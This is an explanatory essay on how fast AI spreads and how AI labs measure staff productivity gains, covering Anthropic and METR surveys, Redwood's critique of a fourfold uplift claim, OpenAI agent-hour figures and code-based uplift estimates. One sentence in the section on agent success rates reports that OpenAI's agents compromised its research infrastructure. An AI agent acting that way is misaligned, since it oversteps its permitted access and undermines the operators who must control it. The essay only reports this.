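The best-known case of insiders using a technology years before everyone else comes from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a laboratory of the photocopier company Xerox. In 1973, when most computer users had to share a machine, PARC built the Alto, a computer meant for one person. It had a mouse, a screen that could show graphics and windows, and a connection to other machines over Ethernet, a network also developed at PARC. Xerox made about 2,000 Altos, mostly for its own offices and for universities.

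Anyone who spent a week with an Alto in 1975 would have correctly expected office workers 20 years later to have a computer on each desk, documents that looked the same on screen as on paper, and a network for messages and printing. PARC's experience was a better guide to these changes than most market research could have been.

Some details would still have misled them. The Alto's screen was taller than it was wide, like a sheet of paper, whereas most later computers had wide screens. The Alto also came with a five-key keyboard on which users pressed several keys at once to enter a letter. Skilled users were fast with it, but hardly anyone outside research laboratories took it up.

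PARC's researchers also had little reason to come up with the spreadsheet, which accountants and managers needed more than computer scientists did. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program that persuaded many businesses to buy their first small computer, came out in 1979 for the Apple II, a machine far less capable than an Alto.

Researchers at Xerox PARC had the Alto computer from 1973, but using it did not show them when such machines would spread. Xerox released a commercial successor, the Star, in 1981. Apple's Macintosh followed in 1984, and Microsoft's Windows first sold in very large numbers with version 3.0 in 1990. PARC's lead was therefore eight, 11 or 17 years, depending on which of these counts as catching up. A claim that an AI lab is "two years ahead" likewise depends on how catching up is defined.

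High prices caused much of the delay. An Alto cost $32,000 and a Star $16,595, while the first Macintosh sold for $2,495. The researchers at PARC expected such machines to become affordable because the cost of chips was falling. They could not have predicted the drop in price from using the Alto every day.

Xerox's head start also did not make it the main seller. The mass market grew out of cheap microcomputers, which companies had first sold to hobbyists, often as kits. Other firms then added windows and mice to these cheaper machines. An investor who judged Xerox by the computers its researchers used would have been right that such computers would spread, but would probably have lost money on the Star.

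PARC is famous because so much of what its researchers used spread, which makes it look more typical than it is. AT&T had a working video telephone in the 1960s and launched a Picturephone service in 1970, but customers didn't want it at the price. A fair count of how often insiders' tools spread would include many such products, most of which never became famous.

### Whether AI will spread in the same way

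In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They separate the invention of new methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them and the slower adaptation of whole industries, and argue that each has its own speed limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for much stronger models. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more. In medicine, for example, they think AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such obstacles as problems to work on, and ask how testing could be made faster.

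Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerns people who already have access. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reports that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. It also criticizes a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. They say the total was only 200 million a year later. Curious people had tried it at once, but two months was too short for anyone to rebuild a job around it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan contrasted the 40% of US adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours in which they used it. Those figures are old by now, but they show the same difference between having used a technology and relying on it that Comin and Mestieri found among countries.

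AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because new models arrive over the internet, on computers that offices already own. Electricity needed wires and power stations, and hybrid corn needed a breeding programme for each region. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that internet delivery has probably made diffusion slightly faster, since people no longer wait years for access.

One of their own examples suggests that the effect can be more than slight. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a feature that chose the model automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically. Many users had been held back by having to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI could remove that obstacle for everyone at once, whereas a seed company could not replant its customers' fields overnight. But the change affected individuals who already used ChatGPT, and a hospital would need more than a software update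 to change who signs off prescriptions.

AI may also help to install itself. An agent can write the software that links it to an old records system, convert the files, and draft instructions for the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. If most of the delay comes from such technical work, better models will shorten it, and forecasts based on electrification will be too pessimistic. If it comes from disagreements over responsibility or from a regulator's timetable, better models will shorten it much less. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, and installation involves both. A test can show whether the agent retrieves the right patient's file, but not whether nurses or doctors should act on its warnings.

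There isn't yet much evidence on how far AI can take over this work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even to farmers, to adapt its models to uses like pesticide advice. This resembles the local breeding of hybrid corn and suggests that installation still required people to do it, at least in 2025. Sending engineers could also be how a vendor learns which parts of the work to automate next.

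*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep spreading as earlier technologies did. The Bass example supports this, since markets of very different sizes can look identical for years, but it gives no more support to extrapolating from a fast start. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts historical comparisons for another reason. He argues that uncertain people tend to pick stories with a reassuring end. His examples come from politics and economic development, but electrification is also a reassuring story, because it took decades and left most people better off.

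In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but expect it to affect economic growth with "long and variable lags". For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline and rates above 10% extremely unlikely. They quote two people at Anthropic who describe faster growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, speaks of perhaps 10 to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher, speaks of an economy that doubles in size more than once in the 2030s.

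Economists and people who work in AI have disagreed about AI for years. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stayed far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they may start from different beliefs about the world rather than about AI. Lab staff have seen more of what the models can do, so their forecasts of what the models can do deserve weight. But they have little experience at work of the delays economists have in mind, because they can change their tools within days and few of them have had to wait for a clinical trial or a new factory.

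## Surveys of lab staff

The simplest way to find out what AI does for people at a lab is to ask them. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times since 2025, and their answers range from getting 1.5 times as much done to four times as much. People can usually remember what they used an AI model for last week, but to estimate how much more they got done, they have to imagine the same week without it.

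### The August 2025 survey

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in several internal Slack channels. It also picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people in each. Of these 207 people, 64 (31%) replied.

Respondents reported an average gain of 50%, up from an estimated 20% a year earlier. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28%. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

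People who respond to a Slack post about AI probably have stronger feelings about it than those who scroll past. Anthropic thought its post could have attracted too many critics as well as too many enthusiasts. Messaging people directly helps, but more than two thirds of those approached didn't reply. If the 64 who replied had an average gain of 50%, and the 143 who didn't had an average gain of 25%, the average for all 207 would be 33%. Anthropic could get a rough idea of the bias by comparing the 68 volunteers with the 64 people who replied to direct messages.

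Responses to Anthropic's staff survey were not anonymous. The first item on the study's questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name, so any engineer who thought Claude was slowing her down had to say so under her own name at a company that sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that some people may have exaggerated the benefits. Collecting names would let Anthropic question the same people again later, but code numbers would do that too.

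The answer options could bias the result in both directions. For productivity, respondents chose between getting less done, no significant change, five 20-point bands for gains of up to 100%, and one band for larger gains. An engineer who had lost a tenth of her output would have chosen the same option as one who had lost half. Six of the eight options were gains, which may have suggested to undecided respondents that a gain was the normal answer.

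The average could be too low because the top band has no upper limit. If the power users, the 14% who put their gain above 100%, are each counted as gaining 110%, everyone else must average about 40% for the overall average to be 50%. But if the power users had tripled their output, a gain of 200%, the overall average would be about 63%.

The growth from 20% to 50% depends on respondents' memory. They first estimated their productivity gain from 12 months earlier and then their current one. Anyone who believed the tools had improved a lot had a reason to put the first figure low, whether or not they remembered it. Those who had joined during the year were thinking back to a different job. The question about the earlier gain also covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the question about the current gain covered only Claude, which would make the growth look smaller, if anything.

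Respondents estimated how much more they got done "in the same time", which measures the volume of their work rather than its value. They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude, and this extra work may be worth less than the rest. Suppose an engineer produces 100 units of work without AI and 150 with it. If she uses Claude for 59% of the 150, that is about 89 units, and 27% of those, or 24 units, are extra work. This is almost half of her gain. If the extra work is worth half as much per unit as the rest, the value of her output has risen by 38%, and if it is worth nothing, by 26%. The calculation is rough, since respondents may have been thinking of hours rather than output when they estimated these shares.

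People may also misjudge their own speed. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced developers overestimated how much AI had helped them. Anthropic replied that METR's developers had struggled with the kinds of task its own staff prefer not to give to Claude, such as those that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge about a large codebase. This is a good reason to think Anthropic's engineers gained more than METR's developers did, but it doesn't show that they estimate the gain more accurately.

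### The fourfold gain from Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger figure in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its tests. Staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, in a survey that METR describes as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic called the result "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". The model was not open to the public, so few outsiders could compare the estimate with their own experience.

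*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, points out that almost nothing is public about what the staff were asked or how long they thought about it. It distinguishes several things that a fourfold gain could mean. The most demanding, which Redwood calls "serial labor acceleration", is that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one hour, including meetings and thinking. A weaker meaning is that AI helps as much as quadrupling the number of staff, which is less useful because four people can't always finish a job in a quarter of the time. The benefit could be much smaller still if staff meant only that last week's work would have taken them four times as long without AI.

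In a hypothetical example of the last case, an engineer works 40 hours in a week with AI. She finishes tasks that would have taken 50 hours by hand, plus dashboards and extra experiments that would have taken 110. That is 160 hours of work by hand, so she can truthfully say that AI makes her four times as fast. But without AI she would have skipped the extras. If they are worth only as much to her team as 12 hours of ordinary work by hand, her week with AI is worth 62 such hours, or 1.55 times as much as a week without it.

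Redwood's own guess for the serial acceleration is also about 1.55, although it has little confidence in the exact number. Its main argument is about what would follow from a real fourfold gain. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so progress rises more slowly than labour. Redwood assumes that if staff become L times as fast and their computing power stays the same, research goes L^0.55 times as fast. For L = 4 this is about 2.15. It then assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, and that the other third comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster staff don't affect:

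2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

AI would therefore be improving at about 1.75 times its usual speed. If Redwood came to believe this, it would shorten its median forecast for when AI could automate a lab's coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from concluding that today's models are closer to that point than it had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

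The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain, and Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies its formula to three levels of uplift.

| Uplift (L) | AI progress, exponent 0.3 | AI progress, exponent 0.55 | AI progress, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| 4 | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
| 40 | 2.35× | 5.40× | 9.15× |

The last row bears on another estimate in the system card. Anthropic estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the observed uplift to double the overall rate of progress. If the observed uplift was fourfold, they would need a 40-fold gain, which would more than double progress under all three exponents. These numbers are rough, because Redwood trusts its formula only up to increases of about 30-fold. Redwood thinks a gain of about fivefold would be enough to double progress. Either Anthropic has a very different model of how research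 works, or the "four" in its survey isn't a fourfold increase in labour.

The second explanation seems more likely. Employees who answer a quick poll tend to think of the tasks where AI helps them most, and at Anthropic that usually means code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by June 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. An engineer thinking of that increase could easily answer "four" while still spending half the day waiting for experiments and talking to colleagues. Redwood has shown that a true fourfold gain would have large consequences, which people can look for in how fast new models improve, but it has not shown that such a gain is impossible.

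### When low answers are the convenient ones

Anthropic also uses staff surveys to assess danger. In its February 2026 risk report, it used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Here the bias could be toward underestimating what the model can do, since low estimates support the company's case.

METR reviewed that argument in May 2026 and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers (ones that match reality on average) to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR says the surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and in a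 group that small one answer changes the result by more than five percentage points.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. With 130 responses about Mythos, chance error is less of a problem than it was for Opus. But the number of responses doesn't help if most respondents misjudged their gain in the same direction, or if they each had a different idea of productivity.

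### Asking about value instead of speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable. One value question was how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

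The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected a difference because people take on less important tasks when AI makes them easy. If Anthropic's fourfold figure was also about speed, and overstated value by the same ratio, the gain in value would be between 1.9x and 2.7x, which is more than Redwood's guess but well below 4x.

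The value answers have problems too. Someone who says that last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half as much value without it. METR asked both questions partly to check one against the other, and found that the answers differed noticeably. Only about a third of respondents gave answers with no warning signs, although METR considered just 10 of the original 359 bad enough to remove. Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is harder to think about than speed.

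METR also checked the most extreme claims, which came from seven respondents who had put their gain at tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It looked at public examples of work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because of how they described their agents' abilities. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the agents had raised the quantity of work more than its value. It knew too little about the last two to judge. Some exaggeration is likely among the highest answers in any survey, because a large error can put an answer in that group (part of what statisticians call regression to the mean). The same caution applies to Anthropic's power users.

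METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group it examined. They knew about the experiment in which developers had misjudged their speed, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate. But they may have overcorrected. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have fewer chances to switch to tasks where it would help more. If METR's preferred explanation is right, a lab could get lower and more accurate estimates by telling its staff about that experiment before they answer.

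The survey can't show how much technical workers gain in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts responded far more often. About 70% of participants received payment, averaging $200, so some who weren't especially interested in AI may have taken part for the money. METR thinks the true gains could plausibly be as high as the medians, but that respondents might have given lower numbers if they had thought longer.

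METR and Redwood both want better surveys inside the labs but would question different people. METR suggests managers or staff who study productivity, because these people are closer to decisions about whether the tools are worth their cost. Redwood would choose employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't representative of the company's staff. Either group should give more coherent answers than a general poll. But both work for the company selling the product, so Redwood would ideally have an outside organisation conduct the survey.

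### The expectations gap

In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues put the same questions to 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults, which none of these other surveys did for lab staff and the general public. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the employees came from every department and answered an internal poll. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public through an online panel that people choose to join, then weighted the answers to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education and income.

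The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but staff expected it to do more by 2030. Sacher and colleagues listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, US workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their own work by then, while Anthropic staff thought it would be able to do 75% of theirs. More than half of staff put the share at 80% or higher, compared with 5% of US workers.

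In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. Anthropic's staff do have unusual experience. By that August, Wilmers and colleagues found, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. But people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of who applies. Comparing new employees with long-serving ones, or surveying people when they are hired and again a year later, would help.

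Sacher and colleagues turned each person's answers into a growth forecast by entering them into the economic model from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They used people's beliefs about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff are the medians of these individual forecasts.

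A respondent whose answers imply 17% growth might not predict it if asked directly. That figure is higher than the 15% in Korinek and colleagues' "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Staff were more than twice as likely as adults who use AI at work to say that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap in forecasts. The full model also covers innovation and unemployment, but simple arithmetic shows why time savings matter so much. Suppose AI can help with 30% of a worker's hours. If it halves the time those tasks take, she can produce about 18% more in the same week. If it cuts the time to a quarter, she can produce 29% more. If AI can help with 75% of her hours, the gains are 60% and 129%. Time savings therefore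 affect forecasts most when people also expect AI to do much of their job, as Anthropic's staff do.

The belief that widens the gap most is therefore about speed, which METR's respondents rated well above value. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of dashboards that nobody needed, 17.1% is too high even as a summary of their own experience. The public's answers may also be too high, though probably by less, since people who use AI less have fewer chances to do such extra work. The two groups were also thinking of different tasks. An engineer might think of fixing a bug as a task suited to AI, while a teacher might think of drafting a letter to parents. Part of the gap could remain even if both had the same model and equal skill, and the engineer's answer would then be a poor forecast for the teacher. Better models could still raise the teacher's savings to the engineer's level or higher by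 2030.

The treatment of undecided people may also affect the comparison. The public could answer "don't know", which 12 to 21% did, depending on the question, whereas staff could only skip a question. Morning Consult asked half of its public respondents about 2027 and half about 2030. In the 2030 half, only 3,259 people (about 59%) answered every question needed to calculate growth, compared with 82% of staff. The 5.4% figure therefore leaves out many Americans who had no firm view on at least one part of the question.

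The public's answers were fairly stable. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the median estimate of the growth rate was 5.6%, although the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. The growth estimate could still be wrong, but it doesn't seem to depend on that week's news.

### What staff are in a position to know

People outside the labs also exaggerate. Anthropic surveyed Claude users and warned that active users willing to take a survey may report larger gains than the average user. Only 3% of respondents described a neutral or negative effect. Nobody has shown that lab staff and outside users exaggerate by the same proportion, and the staff have more reason to exaggerate. If the proportions were the same, dividing one group's reported gain by the other's would cancel the error, and forecasters could use the ratio to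 scale a lab's gain down for other workplaces.

Self-reports are better evidence of whether gains are growing than of how large they are. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and Anthropic's staff also reported a rise in the year to August 2025. If people overstate their gains by about the same proportion every year, the direction of the trend will be right even though each figure is too high. The rate of growth is less certain, because people will probably give agents more low-value work as they become cheaper and faster, and reported speed will then rise faster than the value of what people produce. Both trends also rely partly on memory. METR wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would avoid relying on memory and show whether their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 was right.

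Staff are most reliable on what they use AI for, because they only have to remember what they did, not imagine what would have happened otherwise. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents used Claude every day to fix errors in code, 42% to understand existing code and 37% to build new features. Anthropic compared the reported mix of tasks with records of actual use, and the two roughly agreed. In interviews, engineers said they handed over work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. But they called the line between the two a "moving target", so a firm choosing which tasks to try first would need a description more recent than August 2025.

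## Usage records, output figures and an outside assessment

Labs also have records of what their agents do, such as how long they run, how many tokens they use and how much code they add. These records cover nearly all staff, including those who would ignore a survey, and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they don't show what the same people would have done without AI, and most measure activity rather than anything a customer would pay for.

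### Agent hours and what they cost

In mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures running time. OpenAI adds up the hours of all the agents, including those that other agents start, and converts them into eight-hour days. Agents therefore run for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day that a person works. This doesn't mean they do three times as much research as the staff. An agent that spends four hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to the total as one that fixes it in four hours, and a better model that fixes it in one hour adds less than either.

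OpenAI also puts a price on this use. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million, which few other employers would spend on software for one person. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so these sums don't show that its managers thought the work was worth that much. They do show how quickly habits changed, since the median researcher had used agents only modestly at the start of the year. (OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

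Anthropic's August figure of six agent hours for every staff hour covers the whole company and counts only agents that employees direct themselves. In the company's research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. That is about six times OpenAI's figure for the same month. Anthropic's researchers may well use agents more, but the two companies may also count hours differently. Agents at Anthropic spend about 80% of a session waiting for a person, so a company that counted this time would report five times as many hours as one that didn't. A bank would have to settle such details before comparing its own logs with the labs' to see how far behind it is.

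### How far agents get without help

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over the last six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken someone four to eight hours.

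If a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a task to an AI, steps in twice for half an hour each time and takes 40 minutes to check the result, she saves four of the six hours the task would have taken by hand. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Many of these were probably open-ended, so the success rates may mainly describe the work that is easiest to check.

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is about how often researchers seek help from colleagues, not how much they use AI. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours where several teams helped researchers with experiments that had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't think they had moved to another channel run by people. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but it concerns time that colleagues no longer have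 to spend helping. Any company with an IT help desk could track requests for help in the same way.

OpenAI expects overall research progress to rise by less than its measures of agent use. As agents take over more coding, the tasks they are worst at fill more of researchers' time, and high-level planning still accounts for very little of the agents' output. Computing power also limits progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, so its staff could have run more experiments even without agents. New security rules can also reduce activity. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI restricted the systems it uses for training. One kind of training then used much less computing power while teams adapted.

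Human attention is the bottleneck at Anthropic, so a faster model doesn't speed up the work by much. For example, in a five-hour session, an agent might work for one hour and wait four hours for a person's answers. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the session to four and a half hours, while halving the person's response time would shorten it to three. Better models will help much more if they need fewer answers than if they only work faster.

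Employees can't read everything their agents write, either. Hochstein recounts that Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee reading 250 words a minute would take to read a week of their own agents' output: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has 168 hours, so engineers have to trust most of the output, sample it or have other agents review it. Accountants elsewhere may have less freedom to do that, because somebody has to sign the accounts.

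Managing agents took up 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, up from 10%, and 29% in the infrastructure group. These are shares of sessions, not of the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains part of this, but the increase was 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Some of the time that agents save on coding has evidently gone into coordination, which a count of code doesn't measure.

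### The same employee before and after

Wilmers and colleagues tested whether agents raise output by following the same employees over time, and found that the employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. This is a better test than comparing heavy users with light users, because heavy users might already have been the most productive engineers.

The comparison covered 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code afterwards, and people later deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by hand. The second result makes it less likely that the extra code was simply bad, but it doesn't show that the code was needed, since people can leave a harmless, unused dashboard in place.

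The employees also chose when to adopt, which Wilmers and colleagues name as a limitation. An engineer who starts a large new project has a good reason to try an agent that week, and would have written more code in the following months anyway. Tracking her over time controls for her ability but not for the project. Anthropic could separate the effect of a new tool from that of new projects by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams a month before the rest.

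Anthropic's results for sales and contracts deserve more attention from other employers than its results for code. As agents spread through the company, it closed more deals per sales representative and processed more contracts. Output also rose among its lawyers and its accounts payable staff, who handle suppliers' invoices. Most large companies employ people in these jobs, while hardly any train frontier models.

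Still, Anthropic's growth makes these figures hard to interpret. A sales representative might have closed ten deals a month before she had an AI agent and 15 after. If colleagues without agents went from ten to 14 over the same months because demand rose, the agent accounts for about one of her five extra deals. Lawyers in a fast-growing company also have more contracts to process, so contracts per lawyer may rise partly because hiring lags behind the work.

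Extra sales can also overstate what the wider economy would gain. If an agent helps a company win a customer who would otherwise have bought from a rival, the rival loses that sale, and some of the gain disappears once both companies have agents. A lawyer who finishes a contract in two hours instead of four saves two hours whatever other companies do, so the legal figures are probably a better guide to what others might gain. They would be most useful if they included how long each contract took and how often somebody had to correct it later.

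Anthropic has also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, down from 27% of new technical staff in early 2025 to 9%. Wilmers and colleagues found that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. A manager who forgoes a hire has more at stake than one who answers a quick poll about productivity. But the company was still growing quickly, so the managers still needed people.

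### From eight times the code to a researcher's uplift

Anthropic's best-known output figure is that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to. Their research hasn't become eight times as productive, because writing code is only part of the job, which also includes choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the extra code implies. Kwa compared merged code per contributor in the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024, and started with a standard economic formula known as Cobb-Douglas:

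research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor U:

U = M^β

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so β is 0.5 and U = √8 ≈ 2.83. Like Redwood's serial acceleration, U covers all of a researcher's work. With this formula, doubling the code raises research output by only 41%, because the number of ideas to test and people to interpret the results stays the same.

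The calculation assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The estimate also depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers spend coding. U would be about 1.9 if β were 30%, and about 4.3 if it were 70%. Kwa treats 50% as a rough median of what colleagues found reasonable, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

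The estimate depends much less on how well code can stand in for other research work. Economists measure this with an elasticity, σ. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else. When it is high, researchers can replace other work with code. Kwa worked out what an eightfold increase in code would imply at different values:

| σ | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
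|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

In the first row, researchers have moved nearly all their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster. In the last row, they spend almost all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel, but only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.39), the point at which small changes in σ stop mattering. With 30 times the code, the choice of σ would matter a great deal. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend coding.

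Kwa also considered that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. With one plausible set of numbers, AI makes writing low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. This lowers the uplift to about 2.5, and it stays between 2.33 and 2.66 over the range Kwa finds believable.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment with open-source developers, those allowed to use AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of around two. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when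 AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and eight times in the next two quarters. Newer models don't seem to be so much wordier that this would explain the later rise.

A lot of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Some people may code with agents more than their research needs because they enjoy it.

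Kwa estimates that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5, and probably more than two. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of the code has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Putting 2.5 into Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood's guess of 1.55. The disagreement is mostly about what the extra code is for. Someone could settle much of it by picking a few hundred of Anthropic's recent code changes at random and asking the teams what would have happened without them.

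A reader of Kwa's note on the forum LessWrong reported that their team could now test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. If teams are limited by a shortage of good ideas, writing more code will mostly produce more failed tests.

Anthropic's code figures aren't comparable enough to serve as a check. In the employment study, commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer are 5.1 times their December 2025 level. In the series Kwa used, code per contributor rose about 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Commits vary widely in size, and the two periods differ. The second series also divides by everyone who contributed code in the past 12 months, so a salesperson who wrote one script counts as much as a full-time engineer. The 5.1 figure can't be used in Kwa's formula, because the formula needs a starting point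 without AI and Anthropic's engineers were already using it heavily by December 2025.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Kwa tried to infer research speed from code, and METR later tried to measure it directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

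METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

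*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider looking only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The labs' records also cover the unreleased models, which nobody outside could have seen at the time.

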